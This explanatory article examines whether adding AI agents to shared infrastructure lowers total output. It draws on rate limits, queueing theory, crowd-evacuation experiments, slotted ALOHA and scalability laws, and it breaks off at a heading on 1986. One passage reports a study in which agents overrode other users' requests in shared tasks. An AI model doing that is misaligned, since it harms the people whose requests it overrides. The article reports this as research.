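# When more AI agents on shared infrastructure make everyone slower

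## What it means for more agents to make everyone slower

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as tool calls or trades, without a person approving each one. Most agents today run on large language models, and nearly all share the systems they depend on. They send requests to the same few model providers, save code to the same hosting sites and trade in the same markets. Shared infrastructure here means any service, tool, machine or market with limited capacity that many agents use at once.

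Some shared infrastructure is already straining. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (a commit is a saved change to code), links a recent outage at the code-hosting site GitHub to "capacity failures" at a new traffic peak. More capacity would presumably help there. The harder question is whether, past some point, a larger or more insistent group of agents gets less done in total than a smaller or calmer one. People who study crowds know effects of this kind, but "slower" can mean several things, which need separating before those findings are applied to agents.

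### Eleven agents on one account

On April 15, 2026, a group of researchers started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write test scripts for security flaws. All 11 sent their requests to the model through one API key, which tells the provider which account to charge. Eight finished, but two lost their connections partway through and a third got a gateway error. Each of those three had already used about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so roughly 135,000 tokens were wasted.

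Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), who describe this incident in *HiveMind*, think the API had ample capacity to serve all 11 agents one after another. They say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved them all. Their diagnosis covers a single incident, and their tests of larger groups used a mock API, but the situation is common. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company sets its limits per organization, so a team's agents share one allowance even if nobody planned it. The lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, not counting cached text. Eleven agents drawing evenly would get about 45,000 input tokens a minute each.

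OpenAI also applies its limits to organizations and projects, and it counts failed requests towards them, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request uses up the allowance it shares with other agents. Both companies also refuse traffic that grows too fast, even when the total is under the limit. A team that launches fifty agents in the same second can get errors at a level of use that would have been fine if it had built up gradually.

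Capacity is the most work a resource can complete per unit of time, and throughput is the work a system actually completes per unit of time. Latency is the time from a request to its completion. The bottleneck is the narrowest point that all the work must pass through, and it sets the capacity of the whole system. In the April incident, the bottleneck could have been the API or the single network proxy in front of it, but the error messages alone don't show which it was.

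Goodput is the part of throughput that is still useful to whoever asked for it. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an Amazon article, Yanacek counts a response as goodput only if it has no errors and arrives early enough for the client to use. (Yanacek uses "throughput" for the requests that clients send, whereas here it always means work completed.) In a restaurant comparison from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a kitchen that keeps cooking for guests who have left has normal throughput and no goodput. The 135,000 lost tokens are similar. The API had answered those requests, so any count of completed requests would have looked healthy, and the waste appears only in a count of finished scripts.

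### Delay, lost output and a system that stays down

In its mildest sense, "slower" means delay. Each request takes longer, but the system completes at least as much work per second as before, so an extra agent may still be worth having.

Lost output is worse, because the system completes less in total than it did when fewer agents were making requests. The programmer nelhage argues in *Systems at capacity* that most systems end up this way without careful design, because once they are full, further requests use resources without producing anything useful. This is usually called congestion collapse, a term from computer networking for any state in which rising demand reduces throughput or goodput. A team in this state could get more done by switching some agents off.

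Some systems stay degraded after the extra load has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, describe it as a temporary shock, such as a spike in requests, followed by a much longer period of low goodput (useful throughput). Switching off the surplus agents doesn't repair such a system. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) notes that in many reports, only drastic steps such as a restart or cutting off communication ended a live failure.

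These can look identical to a single agent because the reply is late in each case. Telling them apart requires measuring how much useful work the whole system completes per second and how that rate changes when the load goes back down.

### The simple queue as a baseline

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, includes a model called the M/M/1 queue, in which only delay occurs. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ (lambda), and one server handles them in order of arrival. The server can complete them at an average rate μ (mu), which is its capacity. Service times also vary at random, following an exponential distribution.

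If λ is below μ, the server is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average number of requests in the system, waiting or in service, works out to ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing that number by the arrival rate gives the average time each request spends there:

mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

So what matters is the gap between capacity and demand. With a capacity of 100 requests a second:

| Arrivals per second | Mean requests in the system | Mean time in the system | Completed per second |
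|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 20 ms | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 100 ms | 90 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 s | 99 |
| 120 | grows by about 20 every second | keeps growing | 100 |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals a second increases demand by 10% and makes the average request take ten times as long. The server is completing more work than before, even though anyone who was using it at 90 will feel that the newcomers ruined the service. In this model, throughput rises with demand until it reaches capacity, and then it stays there. At 120 arrivals a second, the line grows without end, but the server still completes 100 requests a second.

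The queue also recovers after a burst. Suppose arrivals run at 120 a second for one minute and then drop back to 90. The burst leaves a backlog of about 1,200 requests, which the server reduces by 10 a second, so the queue is back to normal after about two minutes. Alvaro and colleagues make the general point that when arrivals are below capacity, a full queue empties in time proportional to its length, and that the model has no state in which it could get stuck.

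Real agents can put less load on a server than this. A coding agent usually needs the reply to one call before it can make the next, so 11 agents that each send one request at a time never have more than 11 waiting. Agyemang and colleagues ran ten agents against two model servers on a local machine, which queue whatever arrives, and all ten finished on both servers, with or without a scheduler to coordinate them. On the mock API, which returned errors when requests came too fast, five uncoordinated agents did fine, but in runs with ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed. Some of that increase comes from how the researchers built the test, because the mock agents stopped for good at the first error they couldn't recover from. But ten agents all finished on one kind of server and most failed on another, so the number of agents can't be the whole explanation.

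### What has to be added to the queue

Crowding alone, then, causes only delay. The worse outcomes require another cause as well.

Suppose every client stops waiting for a reply after one second, but the server still processes every request. At 90 arrivals a second, almost every reply is in time. At 99, the mean response time is one second, and in this model about 37% of requests take longer than that, so the server finishes them after their clients have left. Throughput has risen from 90 to 99 requests a second, but goodput has fallen from 90 to about 63.

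Throughput itself falls only if each request takes the server more work when the line is long. Yanacek gives the example of ordinary computers, which under heavy load spend a growing share of their time switching between tasks instead of finishing them.

When clients that gave up send their requests again, a server can stay overloaded after a surge in demand has ended. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can complete 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer, then retry up to three times. The researchers raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned them to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue was still full and the server was doing almost no useful work. Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would drain at half a request a second and be gone in a little over three minutes. With retries, a new request that has more than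 about 90 others ahead of it is answered after the client's nine seconds are up, and by then the client has sent a duplicate. These duplicates and normal demand are together enough to keep the queue full.

In that simulation, the clients' reactions to delay turned a temporary overload into a lasting one. Timeouts and retries are standard practice, and each makes sense for the individual client. A second server of the same speed would also have prevented the overload, because the spike would then only have matched capacity.

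### The argument from crowds

Three findings about people suggest that agents might run into the same trouble. The first, called faster-is-slower, is that under certain conditions people who push harder towards an exit take longer to get out. Helbing's review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* describes this in simulations, and *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues, 2015) reports it in experiments. The second is clogging, the stop-and-go flow that appears at a narrow door when people trying to pass block one another. The third is that above a certain density a crowd becomes dangerous in itself, because people can no longer move away from the pressure around them.

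The argument that takes these findings to agents has three steps:

1. Crowd effects come from identifiable mechanisms, such as friction between bodies in a doorway.
2. Agent systems contain counterparts of these mechanisms.
3. The remedies that work for crowds therefore carry over to agents.

The opening step has decent support. In *When slower is faster*, a survey of cases from evacuations to fisheries, Gershenson and Helbing (2015) cite work on aircraft evacuation in which competitive passengers got out more slowly through narrow doors but more quickly through wide ones. Since the slowdown disappears when the door is wider, it looks much more like a result of geometry and contact than of something deep about human panic.

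Gershenson and Helbing also offer a general test for when a system can do worse as its parts try to do better. They hold that the system must contain an instability, something must amplify it, and the system must then settle into a new, inefficient state that could be called overloaded. The queue with retries passes this test, but the simple queue fails because it has no inefficient state to settle into while demand is below capacity. The test is useful but loose enough to include overfishing and badly timed traffic lights as well, and Gershenson and Helbing leave open whether a single mathematical framework fits all their cases. Passing the test shows that a system can get trapped, but gives little indication of whether a remedy meant for crowds would free it.

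The second step takes the most work. Requests don't physically push against each other, so the counterpart has to be a process by which one agent's effort uses up capacity that others needed. Retries are a clear candidate. But many agents can share resources without harm. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents with a shared database that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had done in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the proof took 30 hours. The two teams ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, but it does show that a thousand agents don't necessarily get in each other's way.

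Not every group failure is congestion. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had simulated users share things like a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew. Part of the problem was that agents overrode other users' requests, which extra capacity would not fix. In a different experiment, described in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that whether more sophisticated agents overloaded a resource more than simple ones or less depended on the capacity per agent, though the simplest agents were built with the right odds of holding back.

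The "therefore" in the last step depends on the assumption that a remedy works by acting on the shared mechanism, and that no other difference between the two settings stops it from working. Some differences make remedies easier to apply to computers. For example, a cloud service can add servers while the load is rising, but nobody can widen a door during an evacuation. However, AWS warns that automatic scaling can be too slow for a sudden spike, and that the service then has to turn some requests away until the new capacity arrives.

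## Faster-is-slower and clogging at a narrow door

People leaving a crowded building are usually told not to rush or push, so that everyone gets out sooner. Much of the scientific support for this advice comes from a computer model. In *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000) modelled people leaving a room and found that past a certain point, greater eagerness to leave slowed the whole crowd. Nearly 3,000 papers had cited the work by 2023, according to *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023). Experiments with real people, both before and after the model, only partly agree with it.

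### The forces in the model

The social force model treats each person as a disc that obeys Newton's law of motion:

mass × acceleration = drive towards the exit + forces from other people + forces from walls

Some of these forces are physical and some are psychological. People keep their distance from strangers, and the model represents that habit as a push, even though a stranger 20 cm away exerts no physical force on them. Three forces act between any two people, and walls exert the same three on people.

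| Force | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the exit | m(v₀ − v)/τ | 240 newtons for someone standing still who wants to walk at 1.5 m/s |
| Repulsion | A × exp(−gap/B) | 164 newtons at a gap of 20 cm, 2,000 when two people just touch |
| Body contact | k × overlap | 1,200 newtons when bodies compress by 1 cm |
| Sliding friction | κ × overlap × sliding speed | 1,200 newtons at 1 cm of compression and 0.5 m/s |

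Here m is a person's mass (80 kg, for "an average soccer fan"), v is their actual speed, and τ is the half second or so they take to adjust it. The constants are A = 2,000 newtons, B = 8 cm, k = 120,000 kg/s² and κ = 240,000 kg/(m·s). Repulsion and body contact push two people apart. Friction acts sideways and resists one body sliding past another.

The desired speed, v₀, is how fast someone would walk with nobody in the way. A person stuck in a jam can't reach that speed, so v₀ measures how hard they push instead. The pushes add up, so in a single file pressed against an obstacle, the person at the front feels the combined push of everyone behind. If they all want to walk at 1.5 m/s, it takes nine people behind to overcome the repulsion and press the front two into contact, but at 5 m/s it takes only three.

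Helbing and colleagues chose A and B so that simulated people kept normal distances and passed through a metre-wide door at 0.73 people per second, a rate measured for people walking normally. They found no suitable data on escape panics, so the panic behaviour that made the model famous began as a prediction.

### Why there is a best speed

In the main simulation, 200 people with the same desired speed leave a room 15 metres by 15 metres through a door one metre wide. Raising that speed to about 1.5 m/s empties the room sooner, but raising it further makes the evacuation take longer, which is the faster-is-slower effect.

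As v₀ rises, people reach the door sooner and press against each other harder once there. Above 1.5 m/s, the simulated flow becomes irregular. People wedge into an arch across the door, which holds briefly, then breaks and releases a group at once. Above about 5 m/s, injuries add to the delay, because the model turns anyone under too much pressure into an immobile obstacle.

The slowdown appears only if the friction constant κ is large enough. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* notes that it also appears when friction changes gradually with distance instead of switching on abruptly at contact.

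A smaller model shows what friction does. Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect*, reduced the jam to three people: two who stand still, and a third who squeezes between them while the crowd pushes from behind. The crowd's push is βv₀, where β grows with the number of people. The same push holds the two neighbours in place, so it also determines how tightly they grip the person in the middle. Repulsion grows exponentially with compression, which means that compression grows only with the logarithm of the push. Setting the push equal to the friction gives

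time to squeeze through ∝ ln(x)/x, with x = βv₀/A

where x is the crowd's push in multiples of the 2,000 newtons at which people just touch. The formula holds only above x = 1, because below that there is no contact and no friction.

Doubling the push always doubles the force that moves the person forward. Doubling it from x = 1.5 to x = 3 also multiplies the compression, and the friction at any given speed, by 2.7, so the person moves more slowly. Doubling it from 5 to 10 multiplies that friction by only 1.4, so the person moves faster. The delay is longest at x ≈ 2.7. If κ were zero, there would be no friction to oppose the push, and pushing harder would always help.

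The model predicts that enough pressure ends the slowdown, and full simulations confirm this. With 225 people and a door 1.2 metres wide, Sticco and colleagues found that evacuation slowed as the desired speed rose from about 2 to 8 m/s. As the desired speed rose further, to 20 m/s, evacuation got faster and blockages of more than 0.3 seconds became less common. With nearly 1,000 people, the turning point was about 4 m/s. *Microscopic dynamics of the evacuation phenomena* (2020) puts it at about 5 m/s and reports that a crowd that wanted to move at 10 m/s got out in about the same time as one that wanted to move at 2.5 m/s.

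Nobody runs at 20 m/s, and Sticco and colleagues use such speeds partly to represent the pressure in a larger crowd. Their equations leave out injuries, which people would suffer at these pressures. The result is no reason to push harder, but it does show that "the harder they push, the slower they go" is false even in the kind of model it came from.

Helbing and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that looks more like the one retrying clients create in the queue simulation. In their model, people who make slow progress want to move faster. Waiting makes them push, pushing can slow people's exit, and a slower exit means more waiting. A brief obstruction, such as a few people walking the other way, can start the loop.

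### Bursts, gaps and the average wait

Researchers can learn little about how a crowd got through a door from the total evacuation time, so they record when each person passes and study the time between one person and the next. Two patterns appear repeatedly.

The number of people who get out between one clog and the next follows an exponential distribution. We would expect this if each exit had the same small chance of being followed by a clog, no matter how many people had left since the last clog.

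The gaps have a heavy tail, meaning long ones are rare but much less rare than in an exponential distribution. In a power-law tail, the probability density of a gap of length t falls as t^(−α), and the chance of a gap longer than t falls as t^(−(α−1)). A smaller α means more long stoppages. With α = 6.8, the value for a calm crowd in one of the experiments below, a gap of over two seconds is about 56 times as rare as a gap of over one second. With α = 4.2, the value for the same door with pushing, it is only about 9 times as rare.

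If the power law held for every gap above some shortest one, the average gap would be the shortest multiplied by (α − 1)/(α − 2). That factor is about 1.5 at α = 4.2, 3 at α = 2.5 and 11 at α = 2.1. At α = 2 or below, the average is infinite. The average gap in any set of timed exits is still finite, but it depends on how long the observer watched, because the longest stoppage dominates the total. At α = 1.5, timing ten times as many exits typically makes the average about ten times as long.

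In *Clogging transition of many particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (2014), Zuriguel, Parisi and colleagues report power-law tails for sheep, grains, simulated pedestrians and colloids (tiny particles suspended in a liquid). They define the transition to clogging as the point where the average gap becomes infinite. *Role of cohesion in the flow of active particles through bottlenecks* reports both patterns in small self-propelled particles too.

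No crowd in these experiments came near that transition. The lowest exponent for people is about 4.2, while vibrated silos have produced exponents below 2. The human data may not even follow a power law. In *Flow of pedestrians through narrow doors with different competitiveness*, Garcimartín, Parisi and colleagues (2016) got an equally good fit from a stretched exponential, which also has a long tail but always has a finite average. They speculate that an extremely competitive crowd might have no meaningful average wait, but there are no data yet to show this.

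Pushing can make long stoppages much more common while hardly changing the average. This finding is more modest than faster-is-slower, but it may be more useful for an agent with a timeout.

### The Navarra experiments

The best evidence for faster-is-slower in people comes from a gym at the University of Navarra in Spain. In *Experimental evidence of the "Faster Is Slower" effect* (2014), Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues asked 85 architecture students to leave through a door narrowed to 75 cm. They told the students in every run to get out as fast as they could. In five runs the students had to avoid pushing, and in seven they could push and jostle within reason.

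Runs without pushing averaged 0.32 seconds per person and runs with pushing averaged 0.38, or about 27 and 32 seconds for 85 people. The 95% confidence intervals, ±0.05 and ±0.04, overlap slightly, so the difference is fairly small for the amount of data. The pushing crowd was faster at first, until a jam formed after about ten people had got through.

On a second day, Pastor and colleagues had 95 volunteers use a 69 cm door while following one of three rules: no contact, soft contact, or soft pushing. Sensors in the doorposts measured the pressure, which rose from one rule to the next, as did the speed at which the group approached the door. The tail exponent fell from 6.8 to 5.5 to 4.2, so long gaps became more common. The average gap grew only slightly.

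The approach speeds averaged 0.41, 0.50 and 0.72 m/s, while the slowdown in the simulations starts at a desired speed of about 1.5 m/s. A group's speed over the first few steps isn't quite the same as its desired speed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pushing, more than wanting to walk fast, caused the delay. Garcimartín and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their drills couldn't separate the two.

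Pastor and colleagues also filmed about 75 hungry sheep rushing through a 94 cm barn door. Sheep are more eager in cool weather, so the researchers compared 20 cool days with 15 warm ones. On cool days the animals approached faster, the average gap was longer, and the exponent was 3.3, down from 4.5 on warm days. The comparison wasn't randomized, but it didn't rely on participants following instructions about how to behave.

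The third test used 500 glass beads on a vibrating slope, with an outlet three beads wide. Tilting the slope increased the pull on the beads, and the vibration broke up any arches that formed. A stronger pull moved flowing beads faster but also made arches last longer. Combining the two effects gives a curve whose best point is at an intermediate tilt, much like the minimum in the simulations. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because the researchers could vary the force alone and repeat the test at six angles. Its weakness is that it used beads rather than living things, and *Statistical Mechanics of Clogging* (Zuriguel and Garcimartín, 2020) describes analogies between the two as only qualitative.

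Garcimartín and colleagues' longer analysis of the human drills, covering 46 runs over the two days, found a less consistent effect. At the 75 cm door, the pushing crowd was slower throughout. At the 69 cm door, it was slower only in the middle of a run. Pushing made little difference for the first dozen or so people, and it helped the last few. Runs varied so much that one with pushing could be faster than one without. The narrower door should, if anything, have made the effect clearer. Garcimartín and colleagues take these mixed results as a warning about small crowds, because with 90 people the start and finish make up a large part of each run.

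All the crowds in this gym were also fast by ordinary standards. About 2.8 people per second got out through the 69 cm door, or 4 per second per metre of width, whereas building codes usually assume between 1.1 and 1.8. The "slow" crowd was slow only compared with another group of hurrying students. The simulated crowd was slower than both. Haghani and Ronchi estimated its best time from the graph in the 2000 paper at about 120 seconds for 200 people, which is 1.7 per second through a one-metre door.

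### Doorways where pushing helped

Nicolas, Bouzat and Kuperman (2016), in *Pedestrian flows through a narrow doorway*, ran their experiment in Bariloche, Argentina, with a 72 cm door, a width between the two used in Navarra. They told a randomly chosen share of more than 80 participants to behave selfishly and the rest to be polite. Selfish participants could elbow their way through with mild contact, while polite ones had to avoid contact and keep their distance. Everyone who got out walked around and rejoined the crowd, which gave about 250 exits per run and avoided most of the problems at the start and end.

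People got through the door faster when a larger share of them were selfish. Clogs did occur, especially when at least 90% of the people leaving were selfish, with three or four people forming an arch across the door. But the arches broke up in about a second or less and barely delayed anyone. The polite crowd lost time because people held back and sometimes waved each other through.

*Effects of individual attitudes and motion decisions in room evacuation models* (2016) compares faster-is-slower to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by hurrying but everyone loses if they all hurry. In Bariloche, selfish participants did get through faster than polite ones, so they came round again more often and made up a larger share of the exits than of the crowd. But the group also got out faster when more people were selfish, so individual and group interests didn't conflict. Similarly, an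 agent that grabs capacity as soon as it's free may also help the group, at least until the grabbing itself starts to use up capacity.

Müller had reached a similar result in 1981 with much rougher instructions. *Congestion and pushing at pedestrian bottlenecks*, a 2022 conference talk, reports that he sent 150 to 190 soldiers through openings of various widths and told them either to move smoothly and considerately or to run for their lives. When they ran, clogs were frequent at openings of up to 1.1 metres and absent at 1.6 metres or more. Even so, those told to run got out sooner at every width. Garcimartín and colleagues give Müller's flow at the 1.8 metre door as 4.9 people per second per metre when people competed and 2.1 in normal conditions, or nearly 9 people per second against fewer than 4.

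Müller's data are important because they separate how often a crowd clogs from how quickly it gets out, which people tend to conflate. A crowd can clog more often and still get out faster if it moves fast enough between clogs.

In aircraft experiments by Muir and colleagues (1996), competitive passengers were slower through narrow openings and faster through wide ones, which supports both sides. The researchers offered a reward to the first people out, so passengers had their own reason to compete. They also varied the width within one set of experiments, so the reversal can't come from a difference between laboratories.

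The most direct challenge to the Navarra results came from Melbourne. Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019), in *When 'push' does not come to 'shove'*, tested 114 students with doors from 60 to 120 cm wide and three levels of rush. They expected to find a width below which rushing slowed the evacuation, but found none. More rush shortened evacuations even at 60 cm, although the crowd behind the door reached 9 people per square metre. The bursts of people leaving also got bigger with more rush, whereas in Navarra they got smaller.

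Their explanation is that their participants pushed but never shoved. This is plausible but hard to check, because the Navarra organisers also banned violent shoving, and "moderate pushing" in one gym could easily be rougher than "pushing" in another. People also respond differently to identical instructions. Üsten, Sieben and colleagues (2026) report in *A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics* that some participants in their experiments treated the task as a game while others hung back and avoided the crowd. Until several laboratories measure the force at the door in the same way, nobody can say exactly how much pushing it takes before trying to leave faster slows the crowd down.

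### What the effect depends on

| Experiment | Opening | People | Result of more eagerness or pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller | 0.9 to 1.8 m | 150 to 190 | Faster at every width |
| Muir and colleagues | Varied | Aircraft passengers | Slower if narrow, faster if wide |
| Navarra, first day | 75 cm | 85 | Slower |
| Navarra, second day | 69 cm | 95 | Slower in the middle of a run |
| Nicolas and colleagues | 72 cm | More than 80 | Faster |
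| Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini | 60 to 120 cm | 114 | Faster at every width |

The faster-is-slower effect clearly requires a narrow opening, but reviewers disagree about how narrow. Adrian, Seyfried and Sieben (2020), in *Crowds in front of bottlenecks at entrances*, call the evidence for the effect sparse and limit it to openings under 70 cm with very high motivation. That would exclude the 75 cm door at Navarra, where the effect was clearest. The 2022 talk puts the limit at about one metre. In the most recent assessment, from April 2026, Üsten and colleagues put it at about 80 cm, again with very high motivation. That assessment relies on earlier experiments, and Seyfried and Sieben also co-wrote it. The three figures are therefore better read as different summaries of the same few tests than as progress towards a precise value.

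A door-width limit of 80 cm fits the human experiments best. In the simulations, crowds also slow down at doors of 1 and 1.2 metres, so the model seems to have the right mechanism but overstate the range of widths where it applies. The limit in centimetres is specific to adult humans. Sheep slowed down at 94 cm, and for glass beads a narrow outlet would be a few millimetres or so wide.

Bodily contact is the second requirement. In *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature*, Boari, Josens and Parisi (2013) heated ants to make them leave an enclosure, and the more heat-stressed ants got out faster. Garcimartín and colleagues point out that ants don't ram into each other, so they form no arches. *Fish evacuate smoothly respecting a social bubble* reports that fish also keep their distance and leave smoothly. An earlier experiment with ants produced a curve like faster-is-slower,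 but it used a chemical repellent that turned out to have impaired their movement.

Software requests that only wait in line are more like the ants. Agents would slow each other down as people do at a door only if the extra work they cause one another grew faster than their useful work. Pastor and colleagues list equally demanding conditions: separate bodies under a driving force, a narrowing, friction that can hold a clog together, and a source of energy that breaks it up again.

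The remaining condition is strong competition. *Dense pedestrian crowds versus granular packings* (2020) concludes that the effect needs high competitiveness and perhaps aggressive pushing, and that less competitive crowds get out faster when they try to. Competition doesn't require fear. In a 1951 experiment, Mintz gave groups of 15 to 21 students cones on strings to pull out of a bottle whose neck let only one through at a time. The cones came out smoothly when there was no reward, but the neck clogged when individuals could win a little money.

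Fear doesn't reliably produce competition either. The 2000 paper presents pushing as a typical feature of panic, but Haghani and Ronchi argue that research on real emergencies doesn't support this, and Üsten and colleagues note that people in emergencies often cooperate. One of the sources the 2000 paper cites for its account of panic is titled "The myth of panic". Haghani also co-wrote the Melbourne study, so he has a position in this debate, but the objection doesn't depend on his data.

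The popular version, that people who hurry towards any exit slow everyone down, is therefore too broad. It equates walking fast with shoving, and it extends a result from very narrow doors to exits in general. Acting on it in a fire could lead to deaths, because a crowd that holds back from a wide exit uses only part of its capacity.

The experiments have a bias in the other direction, though. *Pedestrian collective motion in competitive room evacuation* notes that trials with sustained pressure between bodies are scarce because organisers had to keep people safe. In the first Navarra session, staff stopped runs after a few harmless falls and did not count those runs. In a real crush, nobody stops the crowd when someone falls in the doorway. The measured times leave out that risk, which is a good reason to ask a crowd not to push even at a door where pushing would, on average, empty the room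 sooner.

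## How computer systems lose output under load

At a narrow door, friction between bodies can cancel the benefit of pushing harder. The most likely counterpart to this friction in computer systems is wasted work, meaning capacity spent on collisions, repeats, abandoned requests or rebuilding lost state.

### From the door to the server

Suppose a server can do C units of work per second, and every unit of useful work brings w units of waste with it. When the server is busy all the time,

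goodput = C/(1 + w)

With no waste, goodput stays at C however long the line gets, as in the simple queue. A constant amount of waste lowers the maximum goodput but doesn't make goodput fall as load rises. At w = 0.25, for example, goodput levels off at 80% of C. Goodput falls only if w keeps growing after the server is full. Similarly, in the three-person model of a jam at a door, pushing harder slowed people down only while friction grew faster than the push.

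The other parts of the door have counterparts too:

| At the door | At the server |
|---|---|
| Desired speed, or how hard each person pushes | How often each client sends and resends requests |
| Number of people waiting | Number of clients with unfinished requests |
| Width of the door | Capacity |
| Friction between bodies | Wasted work |
| An arch across the door | Jobs that block one another, so that none can finish |
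| An injured person who obstructs others | An abandoned request that still takes up server time |
| Gap between one exit and the next | Time between useful replies |

The arch is the loosest match. Its nearest equivalent is a deadlock, in which two programs each hold something the other needs. A shove can break an arch without setting anyone back, but software usually breaks a deadlock by cancelling one of the jobs, which wastes the work already done on it.

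An overloaded server can also take longer to recover than a crowded doorway. The pressure at a door drops soon after people stop pushing, but a queue of old requests remains after demand falls. The server can therefore stay jammed even after all its clients have returned to sending requests at a normal rate.

### Messages that collide

ALOHAnet, a radio network that the University of Hawaii put into operation in 1971, is about the simplest system that loses output under load. Its stations sent messages to a central computer over a shared channel without checking whether the channel was free. If a station received no acknowledgement, it sent the message again.

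A later version, slotted ALOHA, divides time into equal slots. If exactly one station sends in a slot, its message gets through. If two or more send, they destroy each other's messages and the slot is lost.

Let G be the average number of attempts per slot, including repeats. When many stations send independently, the number of attempts in a slot follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly one attempt is

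throughput = G × e^(−G)

| Attempts per slot (G) | Empty slots | Useful slots | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Throughput peaks at 0.37 when G = 1. At G = 2 the channel is busy far more of the time but delivers about a quarter less.

This is the faster-is-slower effect without physical contact, as a group of ten stations shows. Suppose each has a message waiting and sends in 10% of slots, so that G = 1. Each station then gets a message through in 3.9% of slots, for a total of 39%. (The formula gives 37% because it assumes a very large number of stations.) If one station doubles its sending rate, it gets a message through in 7.7% of slots and the total doesn't change, so doubling looks like a good idea. If all ten double, each gets 2.7% and the total drops to 27%. What benefits one station therefore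 conflicts with what benefits the group, unlike in the Bariloche experiment, where selfish people sped up the whole crowd.

The channel can also get stuck. Suppose new messages arrive at 0.27 per slot, which the channel can carry. The curve reaches that level twice, at G ≈ 0.41 and G = 2. Near 0.41, a small rise in attempts makes the channel deliver more than arrives, so the backlog shrinks. Above 2, the channel delivers less than arrives, so the backlog grows and attempts rise further. If each waiting station sends in 10% of slots, about four stations are waiting in the normal state, and the tipping point is about twenty. One burst of traffic can push the channel past that point even if average demand never exceeds what it can carry.

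Robots that share a floor produce a similar curve. In *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, Hamann and Reina (2020) describe a formula that researchers have fitted to robot swarms, in which a cooperation term grows with the number of robots and an interference term shrinks exponentially. They note its similarity to models of slotted ALOHA. The slotted ALOHA throughput formula, G × e^(−G), is a special case of the swarm formula. The similarity is only in the shape of the curves, though, and is little evidence that the causes are alike.

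Once ALOHA's throughput starts to fall under load, adding more traffic never brings it back up, unlike in the crowd simulations, where enough pressure eventually got people through the door faster again.

### Workers that have to keep up with one another

Collisions are only one kind of waste. When several processors or programs work on the same data, they also have to wait for each other and keep their copies consistent. Neil Gunther, a performance analyst, put both costs into a formula in 1993 that he calls the universal scalability law. For N workers, throughput relative to one worker is

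N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The σ (sigma) term represents contention, the time workers lose queuing for something shared. The κ (kappa) term represents the time they lose coordinating. If each of N workers may have to exchange data with every other, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so coordination time grows roughly with the square of the number of workers.

With σ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Workers | Throughput with κ = 0.001 | Throughput with κ = 0 |
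|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| 31 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 16.8 |

Throughput peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ), or about 31 workers. Going from 20 workers to 31 adds only 5% to the output, and 100 workers produce slightly less than 10 workers do. Without the κ term, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, in which extra workers eventually add almost nothing but never reduce throughput, which approaches a ceiling of 1/σ = 20.

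Real programs follow such curves. Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu (2011), in *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores*, measured memcached, a program many large websites use to keep frequently requested data in memory. They tested three versions with up to 12 threads (streams of work within one program), and throughput in all three peaked at six or seven threads and then fell. They traced the problem to a lock that let only one thread at a time use the stored data. In another comparison, splitting the data into parts with separate locks, and making a similar change to the program's statistics, raised the estimated peak from 22 threads to 48.

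The formula is much better at describing existing measurements than at predicting new ones. When Gunther and colleagues fitted it to data from a Java application server with up to 800 users, it put the peak at about 12,000. Measurements at higher loads brought that down to about 2,000. They don't regard this as a failure of the formula, because the early data showed no sign of the later bottleneck. That's fair, but a team can't run a small test and rely on the formula to find the point where adding agents starts to reduce output.

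Researchers also dispute how much the law explains. In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) derives it from queueing theory. Hamann and Reina object that the queueing model already assumes delays that grow faster than the queue, so the derivation assumes the fall in output rather than explaining it. They also point out that adding workers can sometimes raise output more than proportionally, for instance when each new processor brings extra memory and the whole task then fits in memory. The law can fit such cases only with a negative σ, which no longer represents time lost in a queue.

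For agents, the important unknown is κ, the coordination overhead per pair of workers. With the values in the table, 1,000 workers would get slightly less done than one worker alone. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem clearly did better than that, so their κ must have been far lower than 0.001. Agents that mostly work on separate parts and look things up in a shared database don't all have to talk to each other.

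### The internet's collapse in 1986

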